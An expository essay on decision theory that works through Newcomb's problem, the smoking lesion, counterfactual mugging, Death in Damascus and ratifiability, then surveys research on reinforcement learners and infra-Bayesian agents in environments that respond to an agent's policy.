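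Under both versions, the agent takes one box, because the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. Both drop the assumptions that the environment responds only to acts and that an act is the right thing to evaluate. They also stop discarding possibilities that observation has ruled out, which matters a good deal. They keep the single objective, since the agent still tries to maximize one function of her own policy.

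The notation V(p, r) makes the difference between causal and policy-level reasoning easy to see. Let *p* be the probability with which the player takes one box, and suppose the predictor, responding to a policy *r*, fills the box with probability 0.01 + 0.98r. That is one way to extend 99% accuracy to players who toss coins. Then

V(p, r) = 10,000 + 980,000r + 1,000(1 − p)

With *r* fixed, the payoff falls as *p* rises, so the only self-consistent policy is p = 0, always taking both. If we set r = p, we get V(p, p) = 11,000 + 979,000p, which is largest at p = 1. So the causal reasoner ends up with the self-consistent policy and the policy-level reasoner with the best one. Alice's self-consistent policy also differed from her best one.

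A causal reasoner knows this. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound to taking one box before the predictor studies her, because the binding will cause him to fill the box. Once he has filled the boxes, she would pay nothing for it.

### Playing against an exact copy

An exact copy of the player can take the predictor's place. Suppose the player and the copy play the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms, with the payoffs used earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. They have the same information and reason the same way, and neither can influence the other.

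A causal reasoner treats the copy's choice as fixed, as she would any other opponent's, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential reasoner notes that the copy's choice matches hers, so cooperating is worth 3 to her and defecting is worth 1.

For a policy-level reasoner who cooperates with probability *p*, the copy has the same policy, and if their coins fall independently the payoff is

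V(p, p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

This rises all the way to p = 1, where it equals 3, so she cooperates for certain. But that depends on the numbers. If defecting against a cooperator paid 7 instead of 5, the formula would be 1 + 5p − 3p², which is largest at p = 5/6. Both players would then do best by defecting one time in six, for an average of about 3.08. A lone maximizer never gains from tossing a coin, but someone playing against a copy can, because it is the only way for two identical reasoners to do different things. (An evidential reasoner reaches the same answer if she counts "toss a weighted coin" as one of her acts.)

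The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match obvious by choosing the same payoffs. The copy's cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to the player, and her own defection adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. The payoff table is then the same as the one for the two boxes, with "copy cooperates" in place of "opaque box full."

### The seller who profits from causal reasoners

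Causal reasoners leave Newcomb's problem poorer than others, but this has persuaded few of them to change their minds. They usually answer that the predictor has decided to reward a certain kind of person, and that the contents of the boxes are part of the situation the player finds herself in. Taking both boxes gets her the most money that situation allows. Her case is also helped by the fact that she never loses money, since she expects the opaque box to be empty and so wouldn't pay more than about $1,000 to play.

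*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal reasoner voluntarily loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

The box the buyer takes contains the money only if the seller predicted his choice wrongly. He should therefore expect to get back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An evidential reasoner declines to buy because of this expected loss.

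A causal reasoner starts from the probabilities he has before deciding. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. His choice can't affect what the seller did yesterday, so he expects a net gain of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he infers from his own choice that the box is probably empty and wishes he hadn't bought it.

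Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday the seller, who has already made her prediction, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for a fee of $0.20. The buyer knows that on Tuesday he will reason causally and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by declining both the cancellation and the boxes. A lone maximizer never pays to remove an option, but this buyer does because he foresees that he will use it badly.

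One reply is that the buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then find the $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average. But orthodox causal theory never requires anyone to toss a coin. And a seller who sees him toss it can empty both boxes, which makes tossing the coin his worst option.

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time, she can lower the prize to $2.10. A causal buyer still values one of the boxes at least $0.05 above its price, and the seller still expects to make about $0.055 on the sale. People seem to be predictable enough for this in at least some settings. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human opponents and has won 61% more often than it has lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

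Other replies change the theory. The buyer could follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday, which saves him the $0.20 but doesn't help if the sale is his only decision. Or he could take several sets of probabilities seriously and judge each box by the set least favorable to it. He then buys nothing, and he still takes both of Newcomb's boxes because that is better under every set. This seems the most promising repair, but it gives up the principle that a rational agent has one probability for each state, which the umbrella formula depends on.

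Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends causal theory, would add a condition that decision theorists call ratifiability: an act is permissible only if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she will choose it. Buying either box fails this test, and so does declining to buy. In such cases, Schwarz advises the agent to remain undecided, in a state of mind that no definite choice would improve on. The next section discusses ratifiability.

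### When the act is only a symptom

Evidential theory has trouble when an act is correlated with something bad but doesn't cause it. The standard example is the *smoking lesion*, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

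Suppose that whether someone smokes is a 99% reliable sign of whether she has the lesion. By the evidential formula, refraining is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking is worth $11,000, the same values as in Newcomb's problem. So the evidential reasoner gives up a harmless pleasure to get better news about her arteries, which Lewis called managing the news. The causal reasoner smokes, because her risk is the same either way.

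Yudkowsky and Soares think the two problems differ in a way that neither formula captures. A causal reasoner would gladly bind herself, before the predictor arrives, to taking one box, but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke. The predictor's behavior depends on what she will decide, whereas the lesion was there before she had anything to decide and does not depend on her reasoning. Functional theory lets the prediction vary with the decision and holds the lesion fixed, so its followers take one box and smoke.

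Evidential theorists have a good reply, the tickle defense, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice how strong her desire is before she decides. Once she knows that, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her probability of cancer is then the same whether or not she smokes, so she may as well smoke and gain the $1,000. The correlation would persist only if she didn't know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and recommend that philosophers stop using the example. In a population of evidential reasoners nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be a sign of the lesion.

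A drawback of this defense is that it can lead evidential theory to recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes. If knowing her own inclinations screens off the lesion, it may also screen off the prediction.

It also doesn't help with a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumor is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds:

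- The house is free of termites, and she will pay when she reads the letter.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, there are no termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Under the evidential formula she should pay, even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

But paying has no effect on the termites. It only determines which homeowners receive the letter. If the chance of termites is 1%, people who refuse lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average. People who pay lose the same $10,000, plus $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house is fine, for a total of $10,990. The causal reasoner refuses because paying can't get rid of termites. The policy-level reasoner also refuses, because people who refuse lose less on average.

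Defenders of evidential theory such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price argue that it would go wrong only in very unusual cases. The termite letter is indeed unusual, but a predictor who could send such letters would have a strong incentive to do so, just as the seller has a strong incentive to look for causal reasoners.

### Paying for what might have happened

In some problems the causal and evidential rules agree and both do badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. He can't enforce the promise, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. Once she is in the city, paying causes nothing good and isn't evidence of anything good, so both rules tell her to keep the money. Because the driver can predict this, he will probably leave her in the desert.

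If being left behind costs her the equivalent of $1,000,000, she loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average with a policy of refusing. With a policy of paying, she loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. The policy-level reasoner compares the two policies from the point before the driver decided, so she pays.

Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes works the same way. The predictor puts in the million if he expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential reasoner who can see the million learns nothing more about it from her choice, so she takes both boxes. She expects $990,000 if the box that may hold the million is closed but only $11,000 if it is open, so she would pay for a blindfold. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply, because the predictor's decision depends on what he expects her to do after looking.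 Policy-level reasoners don't need the blindfold, because they act on what they see only in ways they would have chosen in advance.

So far the policy-level view has sounded like ordinary prudence, but it is harder to accept in *counterfactual mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid him $100 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he asks her for the $100. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

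Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse, because they already know how the coin fell and paying would get them nothing. The updateless reasoner compares policies using the probabilities she had before the toss. Paying is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so she hands over the $100. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose life was saved, she gets nothing in return, because she would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had fallen the other way.

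The argument for paying is that she would have agreed to the arrangement before the toss, as anyone should. It seems odd that a rational person should need a contract to make her do what she thought best a minute ago. The argument against paying is that she has since learned how the coin landed. If she follows the first argument, her choice depends on odds she knows are out of date. She pays if she used to give heads a probability above about 1%, and refuses if she used to give it less. So two people who agree about all the present facts might have to act differently because of what they once believed.

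### Two philosophers against functional decision theory

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presses this last point with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation led her to expect the agent to take Right, and she left a note saying so. She would have put nothing in Left if she had expected the agent to take it. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from what she does.

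According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that she should take Left and burn. A policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one in 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless she considers burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill considers this a refutation of the theory, because he thinks someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that is better for her.

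Abram Demski, who works on decision theory in the same tradition as Yudkowsky and Soares, replied that taking Left is the best policy according to the probabilities that define the problem, because nearly everyone who is disposed to take Left finds it empty. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a rule by how it does across everything that could have happened.

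Another reader pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when there is a bomb in it. The predictor would then almost always leave Left empty, and an agent who does see a bomb can conclude that the predictor made a mistake and pay the $100. The theory recommends burning only if the simulation also saw a bomb, so the objection remains unanswered in that case.

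Demski also corrects a misunderstanding about what it means to ignore one's observations. In MacAskill's example, someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since found that she likes hummus better. An updateless agent in her position would order hummus, not avocado, because even by her old probabilities the best policy is to order whichever she turns out to like. She uses what she has learned to select an act from her policy, but not to decide which policy is best.

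MacAskill's other objections apply to functional theory in particular, and I think they do more damage to it than Bomb does. A predictor doesn't have to model anyone's reasoning, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. His prediction then doesn't depend on the player's decision procedure, so the theory should treat the correlation as it does in the lesion case and recommend taking both boxes. But very few people who favor one box do so because of how the predictor makes his prediction. Cases also range continuously from a lesion to a predictor, and somewhere along that range a tiny physical difference must reverse the theory's advice.

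Updateless theory, stated in terms of P(s | π), avoids some of this because it requires only the probability of each state given each policy. But that probability still has to be specified for policies the agent will certainly not adopt. Functional theory has a harder version of the same problem, since it relies on what would be true if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general account of such suppositions. The same difficulty arises for agents that are part of the world they model, as discussed later.

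Schwarz's main complaint is closer to MacAskill's. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, in secret. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options. He adds a case in which the theory's followers seem to do worse overall. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. He prefers a miserable life to not existing, so under the theory he should have children. A causal reasoner in his place would stay childless and enjoy his life.

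Whether followers of functional decision theory "get more utility," as Yudkowsky and Soares maintain, depends on whom we compare. Among everyone who is about to meet the predictor, followers of functional decision theory do better. Among people already looking at two full boxes, causal reasoners do better by $1,000. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime might care about the first comparison, though he would rather change what the agent wants. For example, suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma values the other's payoff as much as their own. Cooperating is then worth 6 if the other player cooperates and 5 if they defect, while defecting is worth 5 and 2. A causal reasoner therefore cooperates, whether or not the other player is a copy.

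MacAskill would keep causal theory and apply it separately to acts and characters. Defecting may be the right act even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates, just as a good policy of keeping promises sometimes requires keeping a promise that it would be better to break. Yudkowsky and Soares find this unsatisfying because, by causal theory's own standard, its followers should stop using it for future dilemmas if they can. They would rather reserve "rational" for a way of deciding that doesn't give its followers a reason to replace it.

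## Choices that change their own merits, and what learning does with them

A causal reasoner who decides to take both of Newcomb's boxes stays satisfied with that decision, even though she then expects the opaque box to be empty. In other problems, just deciding on one option makes the other look better.

### Death in Damascus

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the best-known case in 1978, adapting a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, because Aleppo was the city in Death's appointment book. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death filled in the book weeks ago, using highly reliable predictions, and that he will die only if he is in the city it names.

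Armendt (2019) traces this man's causal reasoning in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, he should leave for Aleppo. But once he expects to leave, he has evidence that the book names Aleppo, so he should stay, and once he expects to stay, he should leave again.

Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and the man trusts the predictions completely. If he thinks he will be in Damascus tomorrow with probability *d*, he also thinks the book names Damascus with probability *d*. Staying is worth 10(1 − d) and leaving is worth 10d. At d = 0.9 the values are 1 and 9, so he should leave. At d = 0.1 they are reversed, so he should stay. Evidential theory doesn't help him either, since each act is equally strong evidence that he is about to die.

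### Ratifiable acts

Schwarz's condition, that an act must still look best once the agent supposes she will choose it, comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey had built the standard version of evidential theory, but Newcomb's problem convinced him that it sometimes picks the wrong act, and he hoped this requirement would fix it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes the requirement precise. Let U(B | A) be the expected utility of doing B, using the probabilities that the states would have if the agent were going to do A. Then A is *ratifiable* if

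U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B

U(B | A) is V(B, A) in the notation V(p, r), so decision theorists' term "ratifiable" means "self-consistent." Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem.

A problem can have more than one ratifiable act, or none. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who predicts the agent's act and, if he is right, gives her 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, even though the second has the larger reward. A Mean Demon instead penalizes her when he predicts correctly, by 50 for the first act or 100 for the second. Neither act is ratifiable, because whichever one she expects to choose, she would avoid the loss by choosing the other.

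Skyrms also shows that an agent who knows herself well enough is certain in advance that she will perform a ratifiable act. It is enough for her to know that she will receive some information, update on it and then maximize expected utility, and to know what she would do in response to each possible result. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent is sure from the beginning that she will take both boxes. Against the Mean Demon, no initial beliefs satisfy these conditions, so an agent limited to the two acts can't consistently know this much about herself.

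With several players, the same reasoning leads back to game theory. The economist Robert Aumann proved that players with common beliefs, who all know that everyone is rational, know that everyone knows it, and so on, must be in a correlated equilibrium. Skyrms points out that ratifiability is the key step in Aumann's proof, although Aumann didn't use the term. If the players also know in advance what everyone will do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

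### Deliberating toward a balance point

Skyrms's model of deliberation gives the man in Damascus a way to stop wavering. He raises his probability of doing whatever looks best at the moment, without becoming certain he will do it, then updates his beliefs about the book and compares the acts again. Suppose he changes *d* by one-fortieth of the difference between the value of staying and the value of leaving. Starting at 0.9, *d* falls to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and so on toward 1/2. At *d* = 1/2 each act is worth 5, so he has no reason to change his mind again.

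*No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2008) makes the balance point a requirement of rationality. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is one, so pressing has an expected utility of 8.9. But 90% of people who would press such a button are psychopaths. Once he has decided to press it, he should expect −89, and he regrets the decision before he has carried it out. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath and regrets that decision too.

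Johnny's deliberation balances when pressing is worth exactly 0, which happens when he gives himself a 1/11 chance of being a psychopath, and so about a 10% chance of pressing. (The figures Arntzenius prints, 9/110 and 10/110, are slightly too low, since pressing would still be worth 1.) By Brouwer's theorem, which Nash also used, a balance point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the rule for revising beliefs is continuous. There may be no balance point if, for example, a predictor pays only people who remain undecided. Arntzenius doubts that any physical system could react so abruptly.

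When there are several balance points, as with the Nice Demon, Arntzenius requires the agent to be at the one with the highest utility. This seems sensible, but it requires a comparison that causal theory otherwise avoids. The agent must rank policies by V(p, p), as a policy-level reasoner does, but only the self-consistent ones.

The philosopher James Joyce reaches the balance point by a different argument. He holds that before an agent acts, she should use any relevant information she can get without giving anything up. She learns something new about what she is likely to do from each round of deliberation, so she should continue until there is nothing left to learn.

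The obvious objection is that the man must still choose one city, even at the balance point, where both acts look equally good. When he sets out for Aleppo, he again has evidence that Death is waiting there. Arntzenius avoids the problem by saying that decision theory judges how confident an agent should be that she will perform each act, not the acts themselves. He admits that this is odd for a theory of decision.

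Armendt thinks the agent should just pick. On his view, causal theory gives correct advice at every stage of deliberation, based on what the agent believes at that stage, and it doesn't require her to reach the balance point. Thinking takes time, and it can be rational to stop early. He uses this to answer Andy Egan, who devised Johnny's problem and similar ones as counterexamples to causal theory because pressing the button seems plainly irrational. According to Armendt, people who share this intuition have stopped after one step of deliberation, and another step would give Johnny a reason to press.

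This is a good answer to the charge that causal theory simply recommends pressing, but it is less convincing as advice to Johnny. The two acts have equal expected value only under the beliefs he holds before picking. Nine in ten people who press are psychopaths, so those who press get −89 on average, while those who don't get 0. A causal theorist will reply that pressing didn't make them psychopaths, which is the same reply that people who take both boxes give in Newcomb's problem.

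The man in Damascus could also toss a coin. If Death can predict the odds but not the result, the toss gives the man an even chance of surviving. The philosopher Paul Weirich rules out this escape by supposing that Death will track down anyone who tosses a coin.

### Environments that respond to a policy

So far the agent has known how the predictor works. An agent that doesn't know can try different acts and see what rewards they bring. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such an agent learns when the environment responds to its policy.

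Their motivating example is a self-driving car. If a manufacturer tests careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is and treat the car the same way on both. Careful driving may then look clearly better. But once thousands of cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front, and the cars take longer to arrive. The test can't detect this effect of a careful policy because it switches driving styles at random.

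A *Newcomblike decision process* has a finite set of states S, a finite set of acts A, a transition rule T, a reward rule R and a discount factor γ, below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Unlike in a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the policy π from which the agent draws its acts, as well as on the current state *s* and the act *a*:

next state: T(s, a, π)

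reward: R(s, a, s′, π)

The rules must also specify what would happen if the agent performed an act its policy never selects. The environment doesn't have to respond rationally, unlike the other players in a game. This suits the car example, because people often reason badly about rare accidents.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, there is one state, and the predictor reads the agent's probability *q* of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability *q* and otherwise 5. The expected values are

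one box: 10q

both boxes: 15q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 10q

the whole policy: q · 10q + (1 − q)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q

Taking both is always worth 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is *q* = 0, which earns 5. But a policy's value rises with *q*, so the best policy is *q* = 1, which earns 10.

In Death in Damascus, staying and leaving are worth the same as before, except that *d* is now the actual probability that the policy selects Damascus. The policy as a whole earns

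d · 10(1 − d) + (1 − d) · 10d = 20d(1 − d)

This is 0 for either pure choice and reaches its maximum of 5 at d = 1/2. Here the best policy, the even mixture, is also the only ratifiable one. But it requires the agent to randomize, which is never necessary in a Markov decision process with a single objective.

### Why Bellman's equation fails

Most methods for learning in Markov decision processes rely on an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman. If v(s) is the most an agent can expect from state *s* onward, then

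v(s) = maxₐ E[r + γ v(s′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward and *s′* is the next state. In words, the best policy picks the best act now, assuming that it also acts optimally later. The agent can therefore improve its policy one act at a time.

The best policy in Newcomb's problem does not satisfy this equation. There are no later rewards, so the left side is 10, the value of always taking one box. The right side is 15, the value of the best single act given that policy, which is taking both boxes. The equation assumes the agent could switch acts and collect the 15 while everything else stayed the same, but an agent whose policy was to take both boxes would get 5.

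### What a learner can converge to

A *value-based* learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows each act in each state, and mostly chooses acts with high estimates. After each step, the method known as Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way toward what the agent has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b))

The learning rate α determines how far Q moves with each update. In a problem with one state and no later rewards, the Q-value of each action is a running average of the rewards that action has produced.

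Suppose a learner starts Newcomb's problem by taking one box with probability *q* = 0.5. Taking one box pays 5 on average and taking both pays 10, so the learner takes both more often. As *q* falls, each choice pays less on average, but taking both boxes still pays 5 more. The learner's average reward falls from 7.5 per round toward 5. Its estimates of what each choice pays under its current policy can be accurate throughout.

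Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their theorem assumes that the learner eventually chooses only the acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy converges, its limit must be ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise the limiting policy would include an act that is worse than an alternative, and the learner would stop choosing that act as its estimates became accurate. Q-learning and two related methods meet the accuracy condition when the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy, as long as the learner keeps trying every act and uses suitable learning rates.

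A second theorem, proved using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy. Continuity is often realistic, since a predictor who estimates a policy by running the agent many times will respond only slightly to a slight change in the policy. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy to converge to. For example, if Death went to Damascus whenever *d* was at least 1/2 and to Aleppo otherwise, every policy would give the man a reason to change it.

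The gap between the best policy and the ratifiable one can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In an example from Bell and colleagues, an agent chooses the first of two acts with probability *p*. The first act pays 1 − 100(*p* − 1/2)², and the second always pays 1 less. The best policy is *p* = 0.505, which earns about 0.5 on average. But the first act is better whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is *p* = 1, which earns −24.

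Several policies can also be ratifiable, and a learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent and its partner each draw an action from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A one time in three are all ratifiable, but they earn 2, 1 and 2/3 on average. In a symmetric game against a partner with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. A learner that converges while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself therefore ends up defecting.

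If a learner stops exploring, its limiting policy only has to be *weakly* ratifiable, meaning that the acts it actually uses are equally good. Every policy that doesn't randomize meets this condition. A learner could therefore keep taking one box because it no longer checks what taking both would pay, and so get the better result by luck.

The result also depends on whether the predictor predicts the agent's act or its probability of choosing each act. If he predicts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way that surprises him, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. With an accurate predictor, taking one box then pays more on average, and an ordinary learner will come to do so. The same algorithm ends up taking both boxes if he predicts the probabilities instead.

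### Learners that never settle

Some learners can't converge. An *epsilon-greedy* learner picks the act with the highest estimated value except for a small fraction of the time, when it explores. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to mix evenly between the two cities, and this learner never does. It may still spend about half its days in each city, but this doesn't help because Death responds to its current policy, not its long-run average. With 1% exploration it earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 per round, instead of the 5 it would earn by mixing evenly.

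A *softmax* learner can mix evenly. It chooses each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), and it gradually lowers the temperature so that small differences between the Q estimates matter more. Bell and colleagues tested softmax on a version of Death in Damascus in which an agent still gets 5 if Death finds it in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. Bell and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for most cooling schedules and half a million for some, and counted a trial as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds.

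Bell and colleagues also constructed the *Repellor Problem* to defeat softmax. It has three acts arranged in a circle, and each act pays more when the next one is more probable. When all three probabilities are above 1/4, each act also earns a bonus that grows with its own probability. The only ratifiable policy gives each act a probability of 1/3. Near that policy, the bonus makes whichever act is slightly more probable look better, so the learner chooses it even more often. When they plotted the expected direction of learning from every policy, the arrows near the ratifiable policy pointed away from it. They prove that softmax with a falling temperature almost surely never converges here, provided it keeps exploring and learns about each act at the same rate.

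A more natural example may be rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, softmax learners kept changing their policy, and epsilon-greedy learners cycled through the three acts in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ever settles, but haven't proved it.

The results don't rule out ordinary learning methods, because most real environments respond mainly to acts. The obvious repair is to estimate the value of whole policies. A learner that tried several values of *q* in Newcomb's problem and averaged the reward for each would find that the average rises with *q*. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of states, and each trial has to last until other agents have noticed the change. The car manufacturer, for example, would have to deploy an aggressive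 fleet long enough for it to gain a reputation.

### Planning for the worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also evaluates whole policies. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. An ordinary Bayesian gives every hypothesis a probability and averages each policy's value over them, whereas an infra-Bayesian may leave some hypotheses without probabilities and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across them.

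Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind for simple problems. Each of its hypotheses is a probability distribution μ over possible histories, together with a scale λ and an offset *b*. If *f* is the total reward of a history, a policy's value under one hypothesis is

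λ · E[f] + b

with the expectation taken under μ. When an observation rules out some histories, a Bayesian forgets them. This agent adds what they would have been worth to *b*, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Updateless decision theory also keeps counting possibilities that observation has ruled out, and for a similar reason. If the agent has only one hypothesis of this kind, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian, as Aryal and colleagues confirmed on four test problems.

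They gave the agent a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and possibly $10 in the other. It takes one box with probability *p*, and a predictor with accuracy α expects one box with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward of the policy is

10[(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

which rises with *p* if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it. The agent took one box above that threshold and both below it, as it should.

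This does less to solve the learning problem than it seems to. The agent started with the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and nothing to be pessimistic about. Any program that maximized V(p, p) would have done the same, so the agent succeeded by comparing policies, and worst-case reasoning contributed nothing.

Other tasks tested the worst-case rule on two-armed slot machines with no predictor. In one, the agent knew only that the first arm pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change every round. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm kept paying more, since an adversary could lower that arm's probability to 0.3 at any time. A Bayesian agent could choose either arm, depending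 on its prior, but if it considered all the allowed values equally likely, it would also choose the second.

In the most informative task, one arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, an agent that chooses the better arm occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent started with no estimate of the probability that its world was risky, while the Bayesian agent started with an estimate that was either right or badly wrong. *Regret* here is how much less an agent earned than it could have if it had known everything about its world.

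| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct estimate (99%) | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong estimate (1%) | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct estimate (1%) | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without having to guess how common risky worlds are. When they are rare, its median regret is about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian. Whether avoiding disaster this way is worth the extra regret depends on how far one trusts an estimate of how common those worlds are.

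The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Its total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its regret per round does not shrink toward zero as a successful learner's would. The experiments leave open whether an agent could discover that an environment responds to its policy, plan for the worst while still unsure how it responds, and end up with the best policy.

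### Environments that simulate the agent

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues propose using such environments as a test. An *extended environment* can run a copy of the agent to determine what it would do in situations it isn't in. This makes it more general than a Newcomblike decision process, which can use the agent's policy for any current state but can't simulate the agent with a different past.

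In one of their examples, the Tempting Button, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, it gets 1 for pressing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button, and gives it −1 if it would press and 1 if it wouldn't. If the agent presses with probability *p* and the simulated copy presses with probability *r*, the average reward per room is

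V(p, r) = 0.25(2p − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2r)

With *r* fixed, pressing is always better, so the only self-consistent policy is to press every button, which averages −0.5. But when *r* equals *p*, the value is V(p, p) = 0.5 − p, so the best policy is never to press, which averages 0.5.

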